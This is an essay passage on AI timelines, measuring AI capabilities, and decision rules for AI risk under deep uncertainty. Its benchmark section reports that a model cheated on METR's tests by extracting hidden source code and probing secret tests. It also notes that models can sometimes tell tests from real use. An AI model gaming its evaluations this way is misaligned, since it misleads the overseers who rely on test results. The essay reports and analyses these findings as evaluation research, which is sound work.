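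Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In follow-up experiments, students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He thinks every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will be open to argument. When a computer won at Go, for example, anyone could say that Go was easier than people had thought.

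Yudkowsky also does not expect experts to see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He once attended a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, they were silent, and then two of them made tentative suggestions.

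We can't infer from two striking cases how often inventors misjudge the future this badly, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He also thought it might become socially acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away only very soon before the end. Many company heads and forecasters now say so openly, so either the end is very close or he overestimated the stigma. He was right that people would go on disagreeing, since forecasters who have all seen the same systems still differ by decades.

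Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that people need an alarm at all. Grace (2021) argues that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that societies usually respond to a danger without one. Evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few brave people speak up early and risk looking silly. She agrees that people are less cautious when others are watching, but thinks this slows the response rather than preventing it. Her view seems more accurate, though the delay still has to be added to the lead time.

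Etzioni proposes choosing the warning signs beforehand. He calls them "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of gas, and they are AI milestones that would be reason to start worrying. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the difficulty that there may not be much time between these milestones and AGI. A sign that comes four years before AGI leaves enough time for a three-year project but not for a ten-year one. If governments and funders then take two years to respond, there isn't enough time for the three-year project either.

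### What a delay costs

Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, 20% in years 5 to 10, 20% in years 10 to 20, and 40% later. Suppose also that every date within each period is equally likely. Ord's forecast is similar, with about a 20% chance in the next five years and a median of 2038.

A funder can start a research programme now or in five years. The table gives the chance that the programme finishes before advanced AI arrives.

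| Programme | Begun now | Begun in five years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years long | 88% | 68% | 20 points |
| Ten years long | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

A ten-year programme that begins now ends in year 10, and there is a 60% chance that AI won't have arrived by then. If the programme begins in five years, it ends in year 15, halfway through the third band, so the chance falls by half of that band's 20%, to 50%. The three-year programme ends in year 3 if it begins now. Three-fifths of the first band's 20% has passed by then, so the chance that AI won't have arrived is 88%. If it begins in five years, it ends in year 8, after the whole first band and three-fifths of the second, and the chance is 68%.

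In general, a delay costs the probability that AI arrives between the two possible finishing dates:

cost of waiting = P(L < T ≤ L + d)

Here T is the time until AI arrives, L is the length of the programme and d is the delay. For the ten-year programme, a five-year delay affects whether it finishes in time only if AI arrives between years 10 and 15. If AI arrives before year 10, the programme is too late even if it starts now.

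Suppose instead that the chance of arrival within five years doubles to 40%, and the chance of arrival after year 20 falls to 20%. Waiting would then lower the three-year programme's chance of finishing in time by 28 points instead of 20. It would still lower the ten-year programme's chance by 10 points, but that programme's chance has already dropped from 60% to 40% even if it starts today. Very short timelines are therefore a good reason to do quick work, but they add little to the case for slow work.

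Slow work can still be worth doing. On Ord's forecast, a book that takes five years has about a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, so it keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for timelines.

The example assumes that research is worthless if it isn't finished in time, although half of a ten-year programme might produce something useful. It also assumes that the research is equally good whenever it starts. If later work would be better, waiting could be the right choice. In the original forecast, for a five-year wait to be worthwhile, the three-year programme would have to become about 30% more valuable, and the ten-year programme 20% more valuable. Those are small improvements, and most people who want to wait think later work would easily exceed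 them.

### Mars, airbags and better tools

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, asking how we could do so productively when we have never set foot on the planet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) gives Russell's reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and scientists are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. Russell thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

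Russell's reply addresses the suggestion that the danger is far-fetched, but Ng also asked whether anyone could do useful work on it. The computer scientist Michael Littman put this second point better in a 2015 interview. He was happy for people to raise awareness and explore the possibilities, but said that proposing specific safety mechanisms before anyone understood AGI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

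Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI safety researchers have published a great deal, which doesn't prove much, since people can also publish a great deal of premature research. Their better answer is that AI is already in use, so safety research can proceed alongside the technology without waiting for a finished product. This is more convincing now than in 2015, when researchers had few capable systems to test.

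Today's systems might still be a poor guide to later ones. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models, nor the transformers they are built on. But McAleese argues that research on current methods is more likely to be relevant if AI arrives soon, because developers will probably still be using those methods. A study of 2026 models is likely to be useful if AI arrives in 2029. If AI arrives in 2050, the study may well be obsolete, but there will have been time to do another. Quick work on current models therefore suits short timelines, while a slow research programme needs to be about something that will outlast current designs.

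The remaining objection, that waiting brings better tools and knowledge, is the strongest of the three, and Ord himself made the best case for it.

### What to do early and what to do late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord compared people who plan for distant dangers to the nearsighted, who can't make out the shape of faraway things. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

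A factor of ten easily outweighs the losses in the table. Ord was comparing 2014 with a time decades later, so a delay of five years would bring a smaller gain. Even so, if a tenfold gain builds up at a steady rate over 25 years, each five years multiplies the value of the research by about 1.6, well above the 1.3 and 1.2 needed to make waiting worthwhile.

Ord still thought some kinds of work were more valuable when done early. One is checking whether the whole effort is going in the wrong direction, since an early correction prevents more wasted work. Another is training, because people who learn a skill early have more years to use it. He also thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to the cause could very well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

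Ord's last reason for starting early was that some research has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and extra workers don't change that. If safety research is like this, money that arrives in the last two years can't make up for a late start. Ord was less sure about this factor than about his others. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

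He therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on setting the direction, building skills and finding recruits, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, make the field academically respectable or attract people to it.

Ord's decade ended in 2024. When his paper came out in 2014, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts was 2040, 26 years away. In a 2026 essay, he put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, only 12 years away. The two milestones are not quite the same, but most of the waiting he recommended has already happened, and much of what he hoped to learn from it is now known. By his own reasoning, direct research should take a much larger share of the effort now than in 2014.

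Another drawback of waiting is that researchers learn which safety methods fail mostly by trying them. Better models will arrive even without safety research, but if every safety researcher waited for the others to learn something, they would learn very little. Yudkowsky adds that putting things off becomes a habit. When his institute was short of money, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He suggests that anyone who means to work on the problem later should spend a couple of hours on it every six months and publish the best plan they can come up with, however bad it is.

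Whether to wait also depends on what a person can contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if fully automated AI research is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately have the most influence if it is closer to two years away, while donors have the most if it is closer to ten, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend effectively until there are organizations and trained people to use them. The note adds that some work for long timelines, such as building up AI safety research in China and supporting politicians who are still in junior posts, can't simply be put off, because it takes a long time to produce results.

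### Safeguards for an unknown date

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan for safety research. One of them, the uncertain timelines assumption, is that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive but that it could plausibly be here by 2030.

DeepMind therefore takes what it calls an "anytime" approach. It wants to be able to put safeguards in place quickly if it suddenly needs them, so it concentrates on ones that fit easily into the way developers already build models. These include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does and restricting who can use its most dangerous abilities. The term resembles one from computer science, where an anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and still give a usable answer.

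Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but say these may not be ready in time. The methods they prefer are more improvised and have "rough edges", but will be ready sooner. They also accept that they have to prepare before there is clear evidence that AI has the abilities they are worried about, a problem they call an evidence dilemma.

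The plan also assumes that AI progress won't jump from today's chatbots to something vastly more capable. If progress is fairly continuous, DeepMind can test its safeguards on each new model, fix what fails and leave the risks specific to superintelligence for later. Continuous progress could still be very fast. If there is a large jump, safeguards that worked on the last model may fail on the next, however quickly DeepMind can install them.

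This is a sensible choice for a company that might build the first such system. The company controls the models, can act within weeks, and would be poorly prepared if AGI arrived in 2029 while its best ideas were still half-finished theory. But if every group made the same choice and AI arrived in the 2040s, nobody would have a ten-year programme to draw on. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected. He rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and would rather have different people specialize in different time spans.

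### Short timelines or only a real chance of them

A sceptic about early arrival might put its chance at 2% in the next five years, 5% in the five after that and 15% in years 10 to 20. On these figures, a five-year delay lowers the three-year programme's chance of finishing in time by about 4 percentage points, compared with 20 in the earlier case. It lowers the ten-year programme's chance by 7.5 points, compared with 10. The sceptic therefore loses most of the reason to start quick work soon, but only a quarter of the reason to start slow work soon.

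The sceptic can also expect to gain more from waiting. For the sceptic, the ten-year programme has a 93% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and an 85.5% chance if it starts in five years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it makes the programme more than about 9% better, and research on a technology that is probably decades away could easily improve by that much. The sceptic should leave most research on specific AI systems until later, and fund now the things that take years to build and don't go out of date, such as trained people and a working research community.

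A real chance that AI arrives within two decades is enough to justify building up the field early, and most forecasters accept that there is one. This part of the argument therefore doesn't depend on short timelines. Doing a lot of urgent research on today's models is justified only if there is a substantial chance that AI arrives while those models are still a good guide. Ord's one-in-five chance within five years would probably be enough, but the sceptic's 2% would not.

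## What is not known about AI capabilities

The second premise is that nobody can say with confidence what advanced AI will be able to do. Researchers have tested current models on many kinds of task, and average scores have risen steadily enough to extrapolate. Some people say that nobody has any idea, but these results show that isn't true. Researchers know different amounts about what present systems can do, what the next ones will do, and how either could lead to harm.

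### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) described three ways to arrive at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down in the same way, but can estimate it by counting how many similar buildings burned in earlier years. Most real decisions allow neither method, so people rely on judgment, which Knight compared to looking into an urn of red and black balls without counting them. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as with the die and the building, and "uncertainty" only for the kind they can't.

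*Deep uncertainty* is a later term from research on long-term policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use it for situations where analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the main forces affect each other, how probable the possible values of the key quantities are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. A shorter definition in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* leaves out the last of these, and it is enough here because hardly anyone disputes that a catastrophe would be bad.

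Unlike Knight's uncertainty, deep uncertainty can come from disagreement alone. If two experts are each confident in different probabilities, a government that has to rely on both is still deeply uncertain.

Next year's weather is mostly a matter of risk. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Manchester on 3 June, but decades of records show how often it rains there in early June, and a farmer or an insurer can use that to plan. The records are a poorer guide to extremes, because extremes are rare and a warming climate makes past years less like the next one.

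Nobody can calculate what an AI model two generations ahead will be able to do. There is also no large set of similar cases to count, because developers have built only a few generations of such models and changed their methods along the way. Researchers can extend a trend in test scores, but they disagree about whether bigger versions of current systems will keep improving. This is a case of deep uncertainty because they disagree about how the process works.

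Many forecasters still put probabilities on future AI capabilities, based on limited evidence. These estimates are better than nothing but much less stable than the probability of rolling a six. One surprising model might reasonably move a forecaster from 10% to 30%, whereas one surprising roll shouldn't change anyone's estimate for a die known to be fair.

### What present systems can do

Researchers can test existing AI models, but the tests become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Test questions also end up in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

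The first problem already affects METR's time horizon measurements. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, but only five of them take a person 16 hours or more, so one more success on them raises the measured success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. A model that completes all five can do 16-hour tasks, but its limit is still unknown.

A second difficulty is that models can cheat on the tests. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these cheating attempts.

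| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

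None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a stolen answer as a success assumes that the model could have done the work, and counting it as a failure assumes that it couldn't have. Neither assumption is proven. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but a tester who relies on the trend to interpret an unclear result will tend to miss a model that does jump far ahead.

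Scores can also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

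ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, built its Standard harness to be the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. Astra's features preserve its private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with these features at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", but only 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest setting.

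OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the company's explanation.

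The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is probably closer to what customers get. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Even the 99.9% score doesn't settle whether Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most real problems don't. ARC Prize does not claim otherwise.

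A success in a fair test shows that a model has an ability, at least in that setting, while a failure may only show that the tester used the wrong setup. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits how much text a model can process in each cybersecurity task so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Models can also sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical.

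Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because tidy benchmark tasks are easier than most real work, so a score is not always a minimum. But a low score alone is not enough to rule out a dangerous ability.

### What the next systems will do

Overall measures of AI ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen fairly steadily, but particular skills have been much less predictable. OpenAI's Sol, which METR tested in June, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% in September, both with the Standard harness. The Epoch index rose at roughly its usual rate over the same period.

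ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, was also surprised. It had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they completed. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

AISI's work on cybersecurity shows how quickly a trend estimate can go out of date. AISI measures models' time horizons on self-contained problems in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

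The same institute published these two estimates three months apart. Over two years, the November doubling time of eight months makes the horizon eight times as long, while the February doubling time of 4.7 months makes it about 34 times as long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Two years of progress from there would give a model that can handle tasks of about two hours on the November estimate, or about nine hours on the February one, and an attacker could do far more with the second model.

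AISI does not know whether the two new models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its data can't settle this, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Experts guessed the duration of many tasks instead of timing them, which adds to the uncertainty. The February estimate, however, didn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out a single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

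One reason for sudden changes in a skill is that many useful or dangerous tasks have a long series of steps. AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step and can't try again after a failure. Its chance of completing the whole attack is then

P(success) = p³²

If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and the steps are independent, it has about a 3% chance of completing the whole attack. At 95% per step the chance is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never completes the attack into one that does so half the time. Real models can retry some steps, so the actual change is probably less abrupt, but the same effect occurs to some extent in any long task.

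Test results for one version of a model can understate what a later version can do. An early version of Mythos Preview had not completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", and neither had any other model. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests a model once before release may therefore rely on results for a weaker version than the one people use.

Experts who have reviewed the evidence don't agree on a narrow forecast. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. The report's first edition, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year because, according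 to Sarma and colleagues, capabilities advanced too fast for an annual schedule.

More research might narrow this range. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research by their importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Of the 105 areas, the study of how particular abilities emerge as models get bigger ranked first. Only three experts rated its importance and four its tractability, so its exact rank means little. But six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities, which suggests that specialists see the lack of good measurements as a problem they can do something about.

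### How ability turns into harm

A model that can do something dangerous in a test won't necessarily cause harm. Someone has to misuse it, or the model itself has to act badly. That person or model also needs the right access or materials and has to get past any defences. The networks in AISI's simulated attacks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside them. AISI says its results do not show how well the same abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

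Biology has some of the best direct evidence on this question. Leading models do better than experts on tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Governments and AI companies worry that this ability could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI help makes a difference in a real laboratory.

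The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

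Very few people completed all three tasks: 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the group with AI and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also got further through the procedures, with more people still going than in the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

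Hong and colleagues then combined the results for all the tasks. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from making a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, though it uses more of the data.

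The trial's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that mid-2025 models were harmless. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The study by Hong and colleagues is even weaker evidence about newer models. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photo of their work. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, a mistake that later systems may make less often. A trained biologist might have noticed such errors and got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

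But the trial doesn't show that newer models are dangerous, either. In some ways the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and could do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial also gives a reason to distrust predictions based on written tests. Biology experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both predictions were too high, and the large advantage they expected for the AI group didn't appear. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

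AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. This is consistent with the trial, because writing a plan is a different task from carrying it out. AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but that finding means little without a comparison group, since more than half of the trial's participants without AI also grew cells.

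The evidence therefore suggests that AI helps somewhat, but how much is very uncertain. Better models could help much more, or most of the difficulty could remain in parts of the work where talking to a model doesn't help. The obvious way to find out would be a similar trial with 2026 models, preferably with more participants and easier intermediate goals.

### Whether steady progress makes the uncertainty smaller

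Critics can reasonably object that claims of deep uncertainty are exaggerated. AI progress looks unusually regular for a new technology, at least when measured by METR's time horizons and the Epoch index. Even Sarma and colleagues, who stress the uncertainty of AI forecasts more than most, accept that trends in computing power and the regular improvement in performance with scale have real predictive value.

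The trend in the Epoch index has held for two years, so a forecaster has a sound basis for expecting next year's best model to score about 14 points higher. For overall ability a year or so ahead, the uncertainty is closer to Knight's risk, where probabilities can be estimated, than to deep uncertainty. The uncertainty is deeper for forecasts five or ten years ahead, because a two-year trend gives less guidance over longer periods.

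Even if average AI capability improves steadily, particular skills may be hard to predict. Suppose an index is the average of 40 skills, and each skill typically strays 10 points from its own trend, independently of the others. The average will typically stray by only 10/√40, or about 1.6 points, so the index would look smooth even if every skill in it jumped around. Real skills tend to improve together, so averaging hides less of the variation than this, but still a good deal. A catastrophe is more likely to depend on a few skills, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people, than on the average of all of them.

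The objection is even weaker for present systems, because the trend is based on the same measurements that are running out. It doesn't address how ability leads to harm, which also depends on laboratories, defences and the intentions of the people involved. Someone who knew for certain that the next leading model would score 181 on the Epoch index, 14 points above GPT-6 Astra, still couldn't tell a hospital whether that model could break into its network.

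## Whether uncertainty is a reason for caution

Uncertainty about how dangerous advanced AI will be is not enough on its own to justify caution. Someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous should leave it alone, but a dying patient who can't tell whether an experimental drug works may be right to take it. To decide, people also need a decision rule, which is a way of ranking their options when they don't know the outcomes.

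Four such rules come up in arguments about AI, and they are easiest to compare on a single choice. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. If it spends the money on health care, it will save 100,000 lives. If it spends it on AI safety research, it will remove a thousandth of whatever risk there is of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. These figures are invented to make the choice close.

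### Averaging over rival estimates

The first rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. After hearing its advisers disagree about the risk, the government gives 60% credence (its degree of belief) to a risk of 0.1%, 30% to a risk of 1%, and 10% to a risk of 10%. The overall probability of a catastrophe is the average of these three risks, weighted by credence.

| Risk estimate | Credence | Contribution to the average | Expected lives saved by research if the estimate is right |
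|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 points | 8,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.30 points | 80,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 point | 800,000 |
| Average | | 1.36% | 108,800 |

The research would save an expected 108,800 lives, so it narrowly beats health care.

A government certain of the 0.1% estimate would choose health care. Uncertainty changes the decision because a risk can't be less than zero. The true risk can be at most a tenth of a percentage point below the estimate but many points above it. The average estimate is therefore over thirteen times the one the government considers most likely.

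Critics object that about three quarters of the average comes from the estimate the government trusts least. If the government gave the 10% risk estimate a credence of 8% instead of 10%, and moved the difference to the lowest estimate, the research would save an expected 92,960 lives and health care would be the better choice. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish between those two credences.

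Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the comments, readers argued about whether to use a geometric mean, which gives extreme estimates less weight. In the government's case, the geometric mean is 0.32%, and health care would easily be the better choice.

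The government treats its three figures as possibilities, one of which is true, so the ordinary rules of probability give 1.36%. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine the opinions of several experts, but the three figures are not expert opinions. The critics have a stronger objection when they ask where the 10% credence came from.

### Keeping options open

Another rule gives extra weight to choices that people can change later. If one possible loss is permanent and better information is coming, it can be worth giving something up to keep an option open until the information arrives.

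Suppose the government can spend an extra $100 million to keep a research team together for five years, and will know by then which estimate is right. If the risk turns out to be 10%, it will fund the full programme and save 700,000 more lives than health care would have. Otherwise it will fund health care. The option is worth a tenth of 700,000 lives, or 70,000, minus the 10,000 that the $100 million could have saved elsewhere. The net gain is 60,000 lives, compared with only 8,800 from funding the whole programme now.

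This result depends on the government learning something in time. If the catastrophe has a 20% chance of coming before the five years are up, the gain falls to 46,000 lives. If the government learns nothing, it will have lost 10,000 lives and will face the same choice as before. The rule therefore favours better measurements of what AI can do and cheap steps that preserve the ability to act, such as training researchers.

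A halt to AI development could cause permanent losses, even though it keeps open the option of resuming later. If AI would have cured diseases, some people will die during the halt who would otherwise have lived.

### Regret and precaution

Unlike expected value and option value, *minimax regret* doesn't need probabilities. For each possible state of the world, the government works out how much worse each option is than the best option in that state. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

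| Option | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if it is 1% | Regret if it is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 92,000 lives | 20,000 lives | none | 92,000 lives |
| Health care | none | none | 700,000 lives | 700,000 lives |

Under minimax regret, the government should fund research even if it gives the 10% estimate a credence of one in a million, because the rule ignores credences. If it removed that estimate from the list of possibilities, however, it should fund health care instead. People who use the rule therefore have to argue about which possibilities belong on the list instead of how likely each one is. That may be easier to settle, because two advisers can agree that a 10% risk isn't absurd while disagreeing about how much credence it deserves.

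The *precautionary principle* comes in weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government that accepts this can't refuse to fund safety research merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. But it still has to work out whether the research is cost-effective, so the principle doesn't settle the choice between research and health care.

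The strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something that might cause serious harm to show first that it is safe. No developer can show this for advanced AI, so the principle would stop AI development altogether. Taken literally, it would also have stopped some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the inventors could not have shown beforehand that it would do no harm.

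### Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) takes radical uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began. It made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks people who reason about the distant future for long enough become pessimistic without learning anything, because it is easier to imagine how a world ends than how a complicated one holds together.

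Cowen anticipates being asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. In his view, Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, and that period is ending regardless of what they decide about AI. Since he expects upheaval either way, he thinks they might as well get something in return. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, that China could take the lead if the US waits, and that no international agreement is realistic.

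Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He couldn't work out what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three possible versions.

One argument against caution is that new inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so we should assume the risk is low until someone proves otherwise. Alexander responds that one could instead look at the dozen or so times that, by his count, a more intelligent human species arose from an older one, and the older one disappeared every time. Past cases can therefore support a risk near zero or near 100%, depending on which ones we pick.

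The second version is that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, and so has about a 1% chance. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, traders or missionaries, or might want only to settle on Venus. Anyone could make the danger look smaller by thinking up more harmless possibilities, even though doing so adds no information about the ship.

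The third is that people should treat a risk as zero until there is evidence for it. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid, when experts said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a catastrophe unlikely. But he also claims that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, which can't be right in general. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them is true. He reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about the question for a long time, so it doesn't come from ignorance.

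His three versions don't include Cowen's argument that people can't choose to stay as they are. That argument is better than those three because it concerns what would happen under each option. It still needs evidence that the world would be about as dangerous if people slowed AI down as if they didn't, and Cowen offers little.

The two men hardly disagree about the government's choice. Cowen supports constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but he objects to restrictions. In an interview he posted two months later as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain.

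### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that restrictions need a better justification, and they criticize the numerical estimates of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, which roughly match Frank Knight's three sources of probability.

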